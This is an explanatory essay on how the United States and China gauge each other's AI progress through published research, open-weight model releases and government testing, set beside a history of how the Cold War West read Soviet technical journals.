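# How Published Research and Open-Weight Models Let the United States and China Judge Each Other's AI

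## What American and Chinese developers publish, and who reads it

The United States and China have the world's two leading artificial intelligence industries, and companies in both countries publish research papers, reports on how they trained and tested their models, and sometimes the finished models themselves, free for anyone to download. They publish mostly for commercial and scientific reasons, but governments read the results too. An official in Washington can download a Chinese model and test it to see how capable Chinese AI has become. An official in Beijing can read what American companies write about the abilities and failings of their own systems. No treaty between the two countries requires anyone to publish this information, and most of it would stop appearing if the companies lost interest in publishing it.

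These systems are mainly large language models, which write text and computer code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi both run on such models. People in the field call the most capable models at a given time the *frontier*, and much of what each government wants to know is how close the other country's models are to it.

### Weights, and how open a model can be

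A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Krywko explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that the weights end up holding much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without asking the developer, and can also change it by training it further.

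The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights private, and outsiders send questions to the developer's servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection for other people's software. The developer of an *open-weight* model posts the weights for anyone to download. *Open-source* is a stricter term, which many researchers reserve for models whose developers also release the training data and training code. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, that few developers go that far. Politicians often mix up the two terms. Xi Jinping called for "open source" at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, though Chinese companies mostly release weights. A foreign tester can measure what an open-weight model does but can't see what data went into it.

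### The documents

A *preprint* is a research paper posted online before peer review, or without it. It usually covers one idea or one set of experiments, in enough detail for other specialists to try it themselves. A *technical report* covers one model. The developer describes the model's size and architecture (the arrangement of its parts), outlines the training, and lists its scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. Developers tend to be vague about their data. A *system card* covers safety, such as whether the model would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, how it behaves when testers try to trick it, and what safeguards surround the product.

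The types of publication overlap. Companies often post technical reports as preprints, and some include safety results in them. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou startup whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025, later published a peer-reviewed report on R1 that includes 12 pages on safety.

In all of these documents, the developers evaluate their own models. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that many of the benchmark scores in circulation come from developers, and that the American government's testing office found that many leading models scored differently in its own tests. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the same office later got weaker results from DeepSeek's V4 Pro in private testing than DeepSeek had suggested in its technical report.

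### What each side releases

Leading Chinese developers usually release a model's weights and a technical report, though not always on the same day. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four of the best-known model families as they stood in December 2025. For each, the developer had published the weights, architecture and code under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify the model.

| Model family | Developer | First release | Technical report | Main contents noted | Licence |
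|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 2 days later | Safety pages in a later, peer-reviewed version | MIT |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | 2 weeks later | Detailed benchmark scores | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | 11 July 2025 | 2.5 weeks later | A section on safety evaluations | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 28 July 2025 | 1.5 weeks later | Detailed benchmark scores | MIT |

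The biggest Chinese release of 2026 followed the same pattern. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights, the technical report and the main software infrastructure used to train it on 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

Leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. They publish system cards, safety research, ordinary scientific papers and some smaller open-weight models. OpenAI and Google, for example, have open-weight families but offer their strongest models only through services they control.

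The United States had nearly twice as many open models as China in 2025. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) counted releases using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, and the number of American ones from 213 to 622. Chinese officials claimed 1,509 in July 2025, but Luong cautions that some trackers count every modified copy as a new model, which can inflate totals greatly. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 open releases from five Chinese labs ranked ahead of the best American open model in December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare models' answers.

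China also has closed models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max while releasing most of the rest of the Qwen family. In August 2026, Alibaba promised to release the weights of its most powerful model, Qwen3.8-Max, within a week or so, as Zhang reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). In November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and promised only smaller versions later, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

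The imbalance is reversed for safety documents. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 releases, and only nine of those had one at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The companies may have run tests in private. The 3.6% figure probably also overstates the contrast a little, because it counts a tiny phone model the same as a flagship, and nobody expects a long safety document for the phone model. Even so, an American studying how Chinese companies test for danger has much less to read than a Chinese analyst studying American companies.

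### Why they publish

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded what its computers could handle. Since 2022 American export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips, and the companies are short of *compute*, the computing power needed to train and run models. This shortage explains much of Chinese companies' openness, because once a model's weights are public, any cloud company with spare machines can host the model for its own customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this lets a developer use capacity that others have paid for and spread its model much further than its own hardware would allow.

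Chinese companies are short of compute, but it is hard to tell by how much. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had five percent of American computing power and was two years behind as a result. The figure is rough, since it comes from a founder talking to investors. Luong reports that four American technology giants spent at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America put the Chinese total at $98 billion, which still leaves a large gap.

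Chinese companies also release open models to win customers' trust. In an interview cited by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai (then better known as Zhipu), said his company has to be open to get into the American market at all, since "people just don't accept your API". A bank in Ohio that won't send its data to a server in Beijing may still run a Chinese model on its own machines. Li also said that his company's flagship model was closed in 2024, and that its leaders changed their minds after they saw how famous DeepSeek had become by giving R1 away. Luong describes how new Chinese companies have used popular open models to attract staff, capital and customers.

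The Chinese state has its own reasons to approve of open-weight releases. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a model whose weights they hold. Government offices, banks and the military can run such a model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Chinese diplomats also present free models as a gift to poorer countries.

Sources disagree on whether all this amounts to a plan. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concludes that open-weight distribution is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, backed by state policy and capital. Luong, writing for a body that is tough on China, leaves open whether Beijing chose this approach or adapted to necessity. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that the government has mostly encouraged open release without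 directly paying for it. The evidence on DeepSeek seems the strongest. The company came out of a private hedge fund and got political attention only after it succeeded, so it doesn't look like an instrument of policy, though state support came later and has grown.

Most of the Chinese companies' reasons for giving weights away don't apply to American companies, which have more compute and customers who already accept their APIs. Luong argues that the American lead rests on training know-how, the design of computing infrastructure and the make-up of training data, and that keeping the weights private helps protect these trade secrets. A system card reveals much less. It gives corporate customers and regulators information to examine, and it gives the company's safety researchers public credit, which presumably helps with recruiting. American companies release smaller open models partly in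 response to Chinese competition for developers, and Chan thinks American labs should do more of this.

Neither list of motives includes informing a rival government. Even if the House committee is right that the Chinese government planned the spread of Chinese models, Beijing's goal was to gain foreign users. As a side effect, American government scientists can test the same models.

### A channel that nobody planned

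A *transparency channel* is any regular flow of information through which one state learns about another's programme. Publication by AI developers is one such channel, and it differs from four better-known ways of learning about a rival.

*Verification* means checking a rival's statements by agreed means. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched those of a plant at Magna, Utah. Nobody has agreed to let anyone check a technical report, and a developer may leave out whatever it likes. *Confidence-building measures* are promises to disclose particular things to calm the other side, as when 35 states agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to announce large military exercises three weeks ahead. AI developers have not made such promises to each other's governments. In *official dialogue*,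 diplomats choose what to tell each other. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) thought the subject might come up again when Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, and it did.

*Espionage* means taking what the owner is trying to hide. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. This category has less clear boundaries than the others. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a think-tank study of Chinese economic espionage, also discusses Project 111, a 2006 Chinese program to recruit 1,000 experts from leading foreign universities, which on its face involved no theft. *Distillation*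 is also hard to classify. It means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The House committee holds that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities that Chinese companies extracted from American models in ways it considers illicit. Several leading Chinese labs dispute this. A company can learn from a rival by reading its published papers or by sending its closed model millions of questions, but the rival has consented only to the first.

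### Western readers

The main official reader in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. By late October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but its earlier reports carry the old name. A writer for Just Security, a law and policy site, counted five of its reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is typical. The 21-page report came out three weeks after the model and rated it as capable overall as an American model about six months older.

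Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models from both countries. It worked with CAISI on Kimi K3, and they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before its weights came out. Working this quickly limited the assessment. Because of how the model was hosted at the time, they ran only a selected set of tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They gave that estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models.

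Congress also reads this published work. The House committee's November 2026 report has a classified annex, so its staff presumably combined open and secret material.

Outside government, universities do much of the work. Stanford's DigiChina project translates and analyses Chinese documents on technology policy, and helped to produce the brief by Meinhardt and colleagues. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs Scout, a service that summarises Chinese-language technology news in English. *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), one of ETO's regular digests, covers an elite computer-science class at Tsinghua University and Qwen's share of the Chinese market, and gives the Chinese source and date for each item. Private groups such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis score models from both countries on common scales, and journalists rely heavily on them. Tom's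 Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, largely summarises such scores and other outlets' reporting.

The universities matter partly because the US government's translations are hard to access. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, an American agency, monitored and translated foreign media for decades. In *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, Cheng (2020) complained that outside researchers had lost access to its successor, the Open Source Center, because only government-approved computers could open its material.

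### Chinese readers

China organises its reading on a different scale. In a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang wrote that the Chinese state has monitored foreign science through open sources under statutes dating back to 1958, and that this helped China develop its nuclear weapons. They put the workforce at some 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives, with more than a dozen professional journals of their own. That number covers every field of science, so only a fraction of these people can be working on AI. Hannas and Chang also note that Chinese has one word, *qingbao*, for both "information" and "intelligence". They suggest this may help explain why Chinese officials turn to published material first, while American agencies mostly use it to support secret reporting.

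The system includes the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which reports directly to the Ministry of Science and Technology. The institute has compiled statistics on Chinese researchers' papers since 1987, according to China Daily. The system also operates abroad. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) described science diplomats in Chinese embassies and consulates across 52 countries, whose job includes watching for technical breakthroughs and finding investments for Chinese companies.

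AI models now read some of this research too. In July 2026 the National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and nearly 100 research institutions unveiled the Aocang corpus. According to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026), it holds 150 million research papers, 120 million patents and 5 million scientific books in a form that AI models can train on, and its makers are already feeding it into commercial models such as Qwen and Doubao. The collection is far too large to contain only Chinese work. Its stated purpose is scientific research, and *China Daily* does not mention any use of it to track American AI, though it would serve that purpose too.

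The US government has no equivalent. Hannas and Chang called its monitoring fragmentary and recommended that it set up a national centre for analysing foreign science. CSET's *The PRC's Efforts Abroad* (2023) again urged the government to give open-source collection on technology more priority. CAISI's testing fills part of the gap, but it covers finished models, not the Chinese papers that come before them.

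Some of the closest readers are developers rather than officials. Chinese labs built many of their first language models on Llama, the open-weight family that Meta began releasing in 2023. Chinese work later influenced American developers too. Luong credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising two techniques that are now standard in frontier models. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which saves compute by using only the relevant parts of a model for each piece of text. The other is having a model reason through intermediate steps before it answers.

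Chinese analysts also read what Americans write about Chinese AI. In September 2026 the news site Huxiu ran a Chinese translation of "Red Lines", a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on the dangers of China's advanced AI. Huxiu titled it *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), describing a rare admission by American hawks of defeat on two fronts, and highlighted a proposal that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release. The magazine that prepared the translation, *Wenhua Zongheng*, told readers to study the report for how Americans think about Chinese AI and not to take it as objective fact.

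## How the West read Soviet technical journals

During the Cold War the United States ran a large programme for reading Soviet science. Soviet researchers, like researchers elsewhere, published to gain posts and reputations, and their journals covered physics, mathematics, chemistry and engineering in great detail. Soviet weapons plants and computer factories were far more secretive. American officials wanted to know about both the research and the factories, and they sometimes tried to learn about the factories from the journals.

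### From the journal to the official

American libraries bought Soviet journals or swapped American ones for them, and from 1948 the Library of Congress published a monthly list of the Russian publications it received. Sinkov's *Soviet Science*, an article apparently written in the 1950s for the National Security Agency's internal journal, pointed readers to specialist titles such as *Automatics and Telemechanics* and to general ones such as the *Reports* of the Academy of Sciences. It also listed the obstacles. Soviet officials classified far more than American officials did, so less was published. Some editions were so small that copies were hard to find abroad. Soviet journals had also stopped printing abstracts in English and French, and few Western scientists could read Russian.

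Most of the surviving figures on the next steps come from *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The National Academy of Sciences formed the committee in 1964. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been paying for research on computer translation for about a decade and wanted advice on whether to continue. The committee first had to find out how the government handled translation in general.

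Many scientists never needed a full translation. Abstracting services such as *Physics Abstracts* printed a short English summary of each foreign paper, which readers could use to decide whether to read further. In a sample of 3,000 entries from *Physics Abstracts*, 14 percent covered papers in Russian and 76 percent covered papers in English. American chemists surveyed in 1962 preferred English abstracts, review articles and translations of single papers. Only half as many wanted whole journals translated as wanted single papers translated on request.

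The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), founded by a group of federal agencies in 1957, did much of the bulk translation. It hired chemists, economists and other specialists who knew a foreign language and could translate at home in their spare time. By the mid-1960s it had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Its output grew from 38,000 pages in its first 16 months to 273,449 in fiscal year 1964. The scientific and technical share fell from about 70 percent to 35 percent over the same period, but still came to some 96,000 pages that year. Government analysts and scientists chose the articles, and JPRS sent the translations to all participating agencies. Outsiders could subscribe.

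Scientific societies translated Soviet journals cover to cover. The American Institute of Physics began with the main Soviet journal of experimental and theoretical physics in 1955, and the National Science Foundation supported 30 such translations in 1964. One had a circulation of just 200, but 19 of the translated journals became self-supporting over 12 years, which is decent evidence that American scientists wanted them.

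The U.S. government also paid for translations with money from surplus crops it sold abroad. Buyers paid in local currencies that it could not take out of their countries, so it spent some of the money on translators in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia. The Israeli contractors worked mainly on Russian material. By 1965 translators in the three countries had produced about 250,000 pages, including 13,000 patents.

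The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD), at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, studied foreign aircraft, missiles and electronics. It used both staff and outside translators, and from February 1964 it also ran a computer that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day into rough English, which editors corrected by hand.

| Channel | Government spending | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| In-house translators | $5.3 million (1963) | varied |
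| Commercial agencies | $3.6 million (1964) | varied |
| Overseas programme paid from crop sales | $1.5 million (1965) | started on Russian books a year or more after publication |
| JPRS | $1.3 million (1964) | 50 pages in 15 days, 100 pages in 30 |
| Cover-to-cover journals | $1.1 million (1965) | 15 to 26 weeks after the journal arrived |
| FTD's machine translation | $0.27 million (seven months of 1964) | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent items |

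In the last step, experts read the material and wrote reports for officials. A typical report is the CIA's *The Soviet Space Research Program* (1959), one of a series of monographs from the agency's Office of Scientific Intelligence. Its analysts combined open literature with classified reports to work out who planned and controlled Soviet space research. They covered events up to mid-May 1959 and issued the monograph in late August. In *The Problem of Scientific Surprise*, an article the CIA later declassified, Ostensoe also wanted a way to estimate from current Soviet research which advances were likely to come next, though he warned against expecting precision.

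Delays persisted into the last years of the Soviet Union. JPRS's *USSR* (1990), an issue of its series on Soviet science policy, is dated 23 July and opens with an interview-style piece by the physicist Alexei Abrikosov that *Izvestiya* had printed on 21 April. A three-month delay matters little for an article about how a physics institute is organised, but it would matter a great deal for a technology that changes every few weeks.

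### Whether anyone needed more translation

ALPAC estimated that the government spent about $13 million a year on translation and the country as a whole about $22 million. This was tiny compared with federal spending on research. The committee found no shortage of translators. More than 500 had registered for work with the employment office in Washington, and JPRS could have doubled its output immediately. As far as the committee could tell, the government and the societies were already translating all the Soviet literature for which there was "any obvious demand". It found no intelligence agency asking for more money for human translators. Several people told it that there were too few analysts to use what the translators already produced.

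The committee judged machine translation harshly. It reported a test in which people read different English translations of Russian physics papers and then answered questions. Readers of the raw machine output scored 29 percent lower on comprehension and read 21 percent more slowly than readers of a human translation. Even after editors had corrected the output, readers scored 13 percent lower. The systems handled words with several meanings poorly, and some printed all the options. One version of an article on space biology listed "onion/bow" among the seeds that Soviet scientists had sent into orbit, because the Russian word *luk* means both.

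The committee wrote that JPRS could do the FTD's work faster for less than half the price. This comparison seems a little unfair, because JPRS charged $16 per 1,000 English words while the FTD's cost was $36 per 1,000 Russian words, and the committee itself estimated that a Russian text grows by about a third in English. JPRS therefore cost about $22 per 1,000 Russian words. It was still clearly cheaper, especially since the FTD's figure left out overhead and the price of the computer. Nelson (1967) reported the committee's findings in *Science*, and American funding for machine translation soon shrank.

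ALPAC also thought the United States might be translating too much. In one study, editors sent translated Soviet papers to the referees of comparable American journals and asked whether they would accept them. The referees accepted 76 percent of the 25 cancer papers, but only 31 percent of the 36 physiology papers and 23 percent of the 41 biophysics papers. A paper could be rejected because it was dull or because it was old by then. The committee concluded that translators should mostly wait for requests, and called it futile to guess what someone might want one day. It also noted that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field, without needing a translation, in 200 hours or less.

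Thirty years later, Hutchins (1996) pointed out that ALPAC considered only what the American government and military needed from Russian documents. The committee's measure of need is also weak because people request a translation when they already know that a paper exists and suspect that it matters. A lack of requests therefore shows that existing readers are satisfied, but it is little evidence of what the unread papers contain.

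### The Soviet abstracting institute

The Soviet Union gave the same work to one institute, which the Academy of Sciences opened in Moscow in 1952 and which later became known as VINITI, the All-Union Institute of Scientific and Technical Information. It published *Referativny Zhurnal* ("abstract journal"), a series of mostly monthly magazines that eventually grew to more than a hundred titles, each summarising the world's papers in one field. Thousands of Soviet scientists wrote abstracts for it part-time.

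ALPAC reported that in a sample of 350 physics abstracts from the Soviet abstract journal *Referativny Zhurnal*, about 63 percent were for papers in English and 24 percent for papers in Russian, so its readers were reading mostly about foreign work. Soviet readers had the easier task in some ways, since American authorities classified less and most of the world's physics was in a language that many Soviet scientists could read. They had also paid close attention to American journals before VINITI existed, as the physicist Georgy Flerov showed in his 1942 letter to Stalin about atomic research. China opened its own institute for scientific information in 1956, when it was copying many Soviet institutions.

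### Ufimtsev's edge waves

The best-known success of the American system was its translation of a little-noticed Soviet book, *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, a mathematical work on how objects scatter radio waves. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a radio-engineering institute in Moscow, published it in 1962. Soviet authorities presumably saw no military secret in it, since they let it appear openly. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division issued the English translation in 1971.

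A radar sends out radio waves, which make electric currents flow on the surface of anything they hit. Those currents emit waves, and the part that travels back to the radar is the echo. To predict the echo, an engineer has to know the currents. The standard shortcut, *physical optics*, treats every point the radar illuminates as part of an endless flat plate. This works well in the middle of a large smooth panel but badly near an edge, where the currents behave differently.

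Ufimtsev's idea was to calculate the error and add it back. Physicists already had an exact solution for one simple shape with an edge, an endless wedge. For each edge on a real object, he took the exact echo of a matching wedge and subtracted what physical optics would have predicted for the same wedge. What remained was the edge's own contribution:

total echo = physical-optics echo + (exact wedge echo − physical-optics wedge echo), with the bracketed part added up along all the edges.

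For an ordinary aircraft, the correction for edges is small compared with the reflections from the body and engines. But if all the panels are tilted to direct the main reflections away from the radar, the edges account for much of the remaining return, and a designer who miscalculates their effect cannot tell which shapes are better.

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked companies to design an aircraft that radar could barely see. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive design shop in California, came across an Air Force translation of Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how edges scatter radar waves. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, told the story in his 1994 memoir, *Skunk Works*. Overholser proposed describing an aircraft as a collection of flat triangles, calculating the echo from each triangle and its edges, and adding them up. He and his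 colleagues wrote a program to do this in about five weeks. The aircraft was made of flat panels because the computers of the time could not handle curved surfaces. Lockheed's test aircraft flew in 1977 and the F-117 in 1981. The Air Force kept the F-117 secret until 1988.

Ufimtsev's book was only one of the things that made the aircraft possible. Joseph Keller, an American mathematician, had published another method for handling edges at about the same time, so Lockheed's engineers could have made some progress without Ufimtsev. They also needed computers, special coatings, a flight-control system that could keep such an awkward shape in the air, and a great deal of money. But Rich gave Ufimtsev a lot of credit, and he had little reason to exaggerate a Soviet scientist's contribution at his own team's expense.

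By most accounts, Soviet designers took little interest in Ufimtsev's work, and the Soviet Union never fielded a comparable aircraft. An American analyst who read his book in 1971 could reasonably have concluded that Soviet scattering theory was excellent, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that Soviet stealth aircraft were on the way. The case also counts against ALPAC's advice to translate mainly on request, since nobody at Lockheed could have requested the book before anyone had seen a use for it.

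### Rudakov's lectures

In the summer of 1976 Leonid Rudakov, a physicist at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, toured American laboratories and described his group's work on nuclear fusion. Western fusion scientists were used to learning from Soviet colleagues, and had redirected their research a few years earlier because of results from the Soviet T-3 tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic machine. Rudakov's group was instead trying to squeeze a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel so hard and fast that its nuclei fused before it flew apart.

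The simple way to compress a fuel pellet is to fire a powerful beam straight at it. Rudakov explained that his group instead used an electron beam to heat a material around the fuel until it gave off X-rays, which compressed the fuel from all sides. The American government treated that approach as secret. A hydrogen bomb works on a related principle, using X-rays from a small fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel, and officials feared that open work on pellets would reveal how the weapon worked.

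American scientists who knew the idea from classified work had to keep quiet while a foreigner explained it. By most accounts, American officials still treated the subject of his lectures as secret after he went home. The secrecy could no longer keep the idea from the Soviet Union, but it still kept American scientists from discussing it with one another and with foreign colleagues. The Department of Energy lifted most of the restrictions in 1993.

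The lectures showed that the Soviets had the idea and had begun experiments with it, but revealed very little about how close anyone was to a working device. The United States, which had tried to keep the idea secret, later used X-rays in this way at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California. In December 2022, 46 years after Rudakov's tour, the facility used this method to become the first machine to get more fusion energy out of a pellet than its lasers had delivered to the target.

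### The alarm over Soviet cybernetics

In the early 1960s American analysts read Soviet publications about computers and concluded that the Soviet Union might soon run its whole economy by computer. The publications were about *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded in 1948. The historian Slava Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) reconstructs the episode from archives in both countries.

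Under Stalin, the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a pseudo-science. After his death it became fashionable, and Soviet scientists applied the term to almost anything that involved mathematics or computers. In October 1961 the Academy's Cybernetics Council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, timed for a Communist Party congress. The volume proposed regional computer centres that would collect economic data and be linked in a national network, forming "a single automated system of control of the national economy". The Party's new programme promised to apply computers widely in industry, planning and management, and newspapers began to call them "machines of communism".

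These were proposals by scientists campaigning for money and influence, and part of their audience was a Soviet bureaucracy that did not want computers taking over its decisions. Officials reviewed, revised and reorganised the plan until it stopped. But the CIA had only the scientists' enthusiastic publications to go on, or at least gave them the most weight. According to Gerovitch's (2008) history of the network, which the Soviets never built, the agency set up a special branch to study the threat and produced many reports on it. According to one, Soviet policy makers had taken up cybernetics "on an unprecedented scale".

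John Ford, who headed the CIA's work on Soviet cybernetics, took the warning to senior officials. On 15 October 1962 he spoke at the home of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to a group that included Attorney General Robert Kennedy. News that the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Two days later, during the crisis, Ford sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger, President Kennedy's special assistant. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position. On 20 October Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would bring "a tremendous advantage". He warned that by 1970 the Soviets might run whole groups of factories with computers that taught themselves, and that if America went on neglecting the field, "we are finished".

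In November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries. Wiesner, who knew Wiener well and knew the field, assembled a panel that could judge the mathematics as well as the claims. It included the economist Kenneth Arrow, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, and John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later chaired ALPAC. Arrow had already written that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the sum of similar studies inside American companies, and that the Soviets gathered vast amounts of economic data that nobody had worked out how to use. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also took part, later recalled that the panel had called the CIA's document "a fairy story". He joked that an alarming report would have funded American AI research for years.

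The panel dissolved after Kennedy's death in November 1963 and Wiesner's resignation. The CIA kept issuing warnings, and Gerovitch compared several of them with what Soviet institutions had at the time.

| CIA claim | What existed |
|---|---|
| 1964: architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of an automated economic information system, on a site already chosen | The institute that was to design the system had a few rooms and no computer. Its own building was finished in the mid-1970s |
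| 1965: regional "satellite" computer centres would be linked by 1967 | The institute received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine, and installed it in a local high school |
| 1966: some 350 computer centres "might become nodes" in a national network | Most centres had one machine and no link to any other. All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968 |

The institute's first network had two computers. Its economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share the network it was building. The ministry refused, saying that it already got all the money it wanted and that cooperation might leave both sides with none. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see the results of the "cybernetics binge" and could find only one modern automated plant, which bottled champagne.

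Some in Washington disagreed with Wiesner. In 1967 the commander of the Foreign Technology Division, which later translated Ufimtsev, warned in print that a computerised command centre in Moscow might one day impose its system on Americans.

The CIA's analysts did better when they stuck to research. In 1964 the agency produced *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, based mainly on open Soviet literature. The analysts judged that Soviet work on machine search, pattern recognition and machine learning compared favourably with American work, and that neither side had got far with planning and induction. The report described a Moscow conference of about 1,000 specialists in June 1962, where the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov argued that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would itself be a thinking being. The analysts saw these debates as a rare case of intellectual freedom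 in the Soviet Union. These findings concerned ideas and the people who had them, and published papers are a good source on both.

The report was weaker on the state's role. It described a national programme in which a council of the Academy seemed to assign and coordinate most of the research. Soviet sources did describe such a council. But even though the council's economists could not get a computer, the report could easily give readers the impression of a unified effort toward a single goal.

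### Reading complaints as well as plans

At RAND, a California think tank that worked largely for the Air Force, Ware and his colleague Wade Holland read the same Soviet press with more suspicion. Ware had seen some of the machines in 1959, when he visited the Soviet Union with an American delegation of computer experts. *Soviet Cybernetics Technology* (Ware and Holland, 1963) contains translated articles on eight computers from the Soviet bloc, with added notes, one of which warns that an article on the BESM-II contradicted other sources. RAND's readers also had to work out the vocabulary. *Russian-English dictionary of cybernetics and computer technology* (Holland, 1969) lists 2,050 main entries, all for terms they had met in Soviet texts.

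The work grew into a journal, *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, which offered translations, commentary and news. According to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 4*, an index to the last volume, its issues of 1967 to 1969 had appeared under the title *Soviet Cybernetics: Recent News Items*. The editors printed Soviet plans, but they also printed Soviet complaints, often side by side:

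- An issue from 1970, Holland's *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 6*, carried a report by a leading Soviet computer expert to his own country's programmers. It dealt with a five-year gap in programming, faults in hardware design and research that repeated earlier research.
- In 1971, Holland's *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 1, No. 2* reported that some 30 automated management systems for whole industries or economic sectors were on the way. It also reported that one of the ministries involved in the electrical industry had found only 27 percent of the engineers and 40 percent of the applied mathematicians it was looking for.
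- By 1973, Holland's *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 3, No. 1* could report from the Soviet press that such a system typically took 250 man-years to develop. A much-praised one at a television factory in Lvov needed more accounting staff than before.

Complaints by Soviet experts and newspapers were far better evidence about deployment than anything in *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and they were just as public. A Soviet expert who told his colleagues that they were five years behind gained nothing by exaggerating Soviet strength. A newspaper that blamed a ministry for bad computers might be taking sides in a bureaucratic quarrel, but it was unlikely to be overstating Soviet progress. The CIA's mistake over cybernetics came from relying on writers who wanted the system built, and these sources offered some correction. They were still patchy, because a complaint about one factory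 didn't show how many others were in the same state.

In the last decade of the Cold War, the government also hired working scientists to read Soviet research in their own fields. The Foreign Applied Sciences Assessment Center (FASAC), run by the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, assembled panels of American researchers to review areas of Soviet science. Eight scientists wrote FASAC's *Soviet Space Science Research*. They already knew the Soviet literature and many of its authors, and they read more papers for the report, along with popular articles and news releases. FASAC's *The Soviet applied information sciences in a time of change* covered artificial intelligence, computer architecture, networks, image processing and microelectronics, among other subjects. It drew on earlier panels, their members' judgement and public sources, and tried to estimate how the political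 reforms then under way would affect Soviet research.

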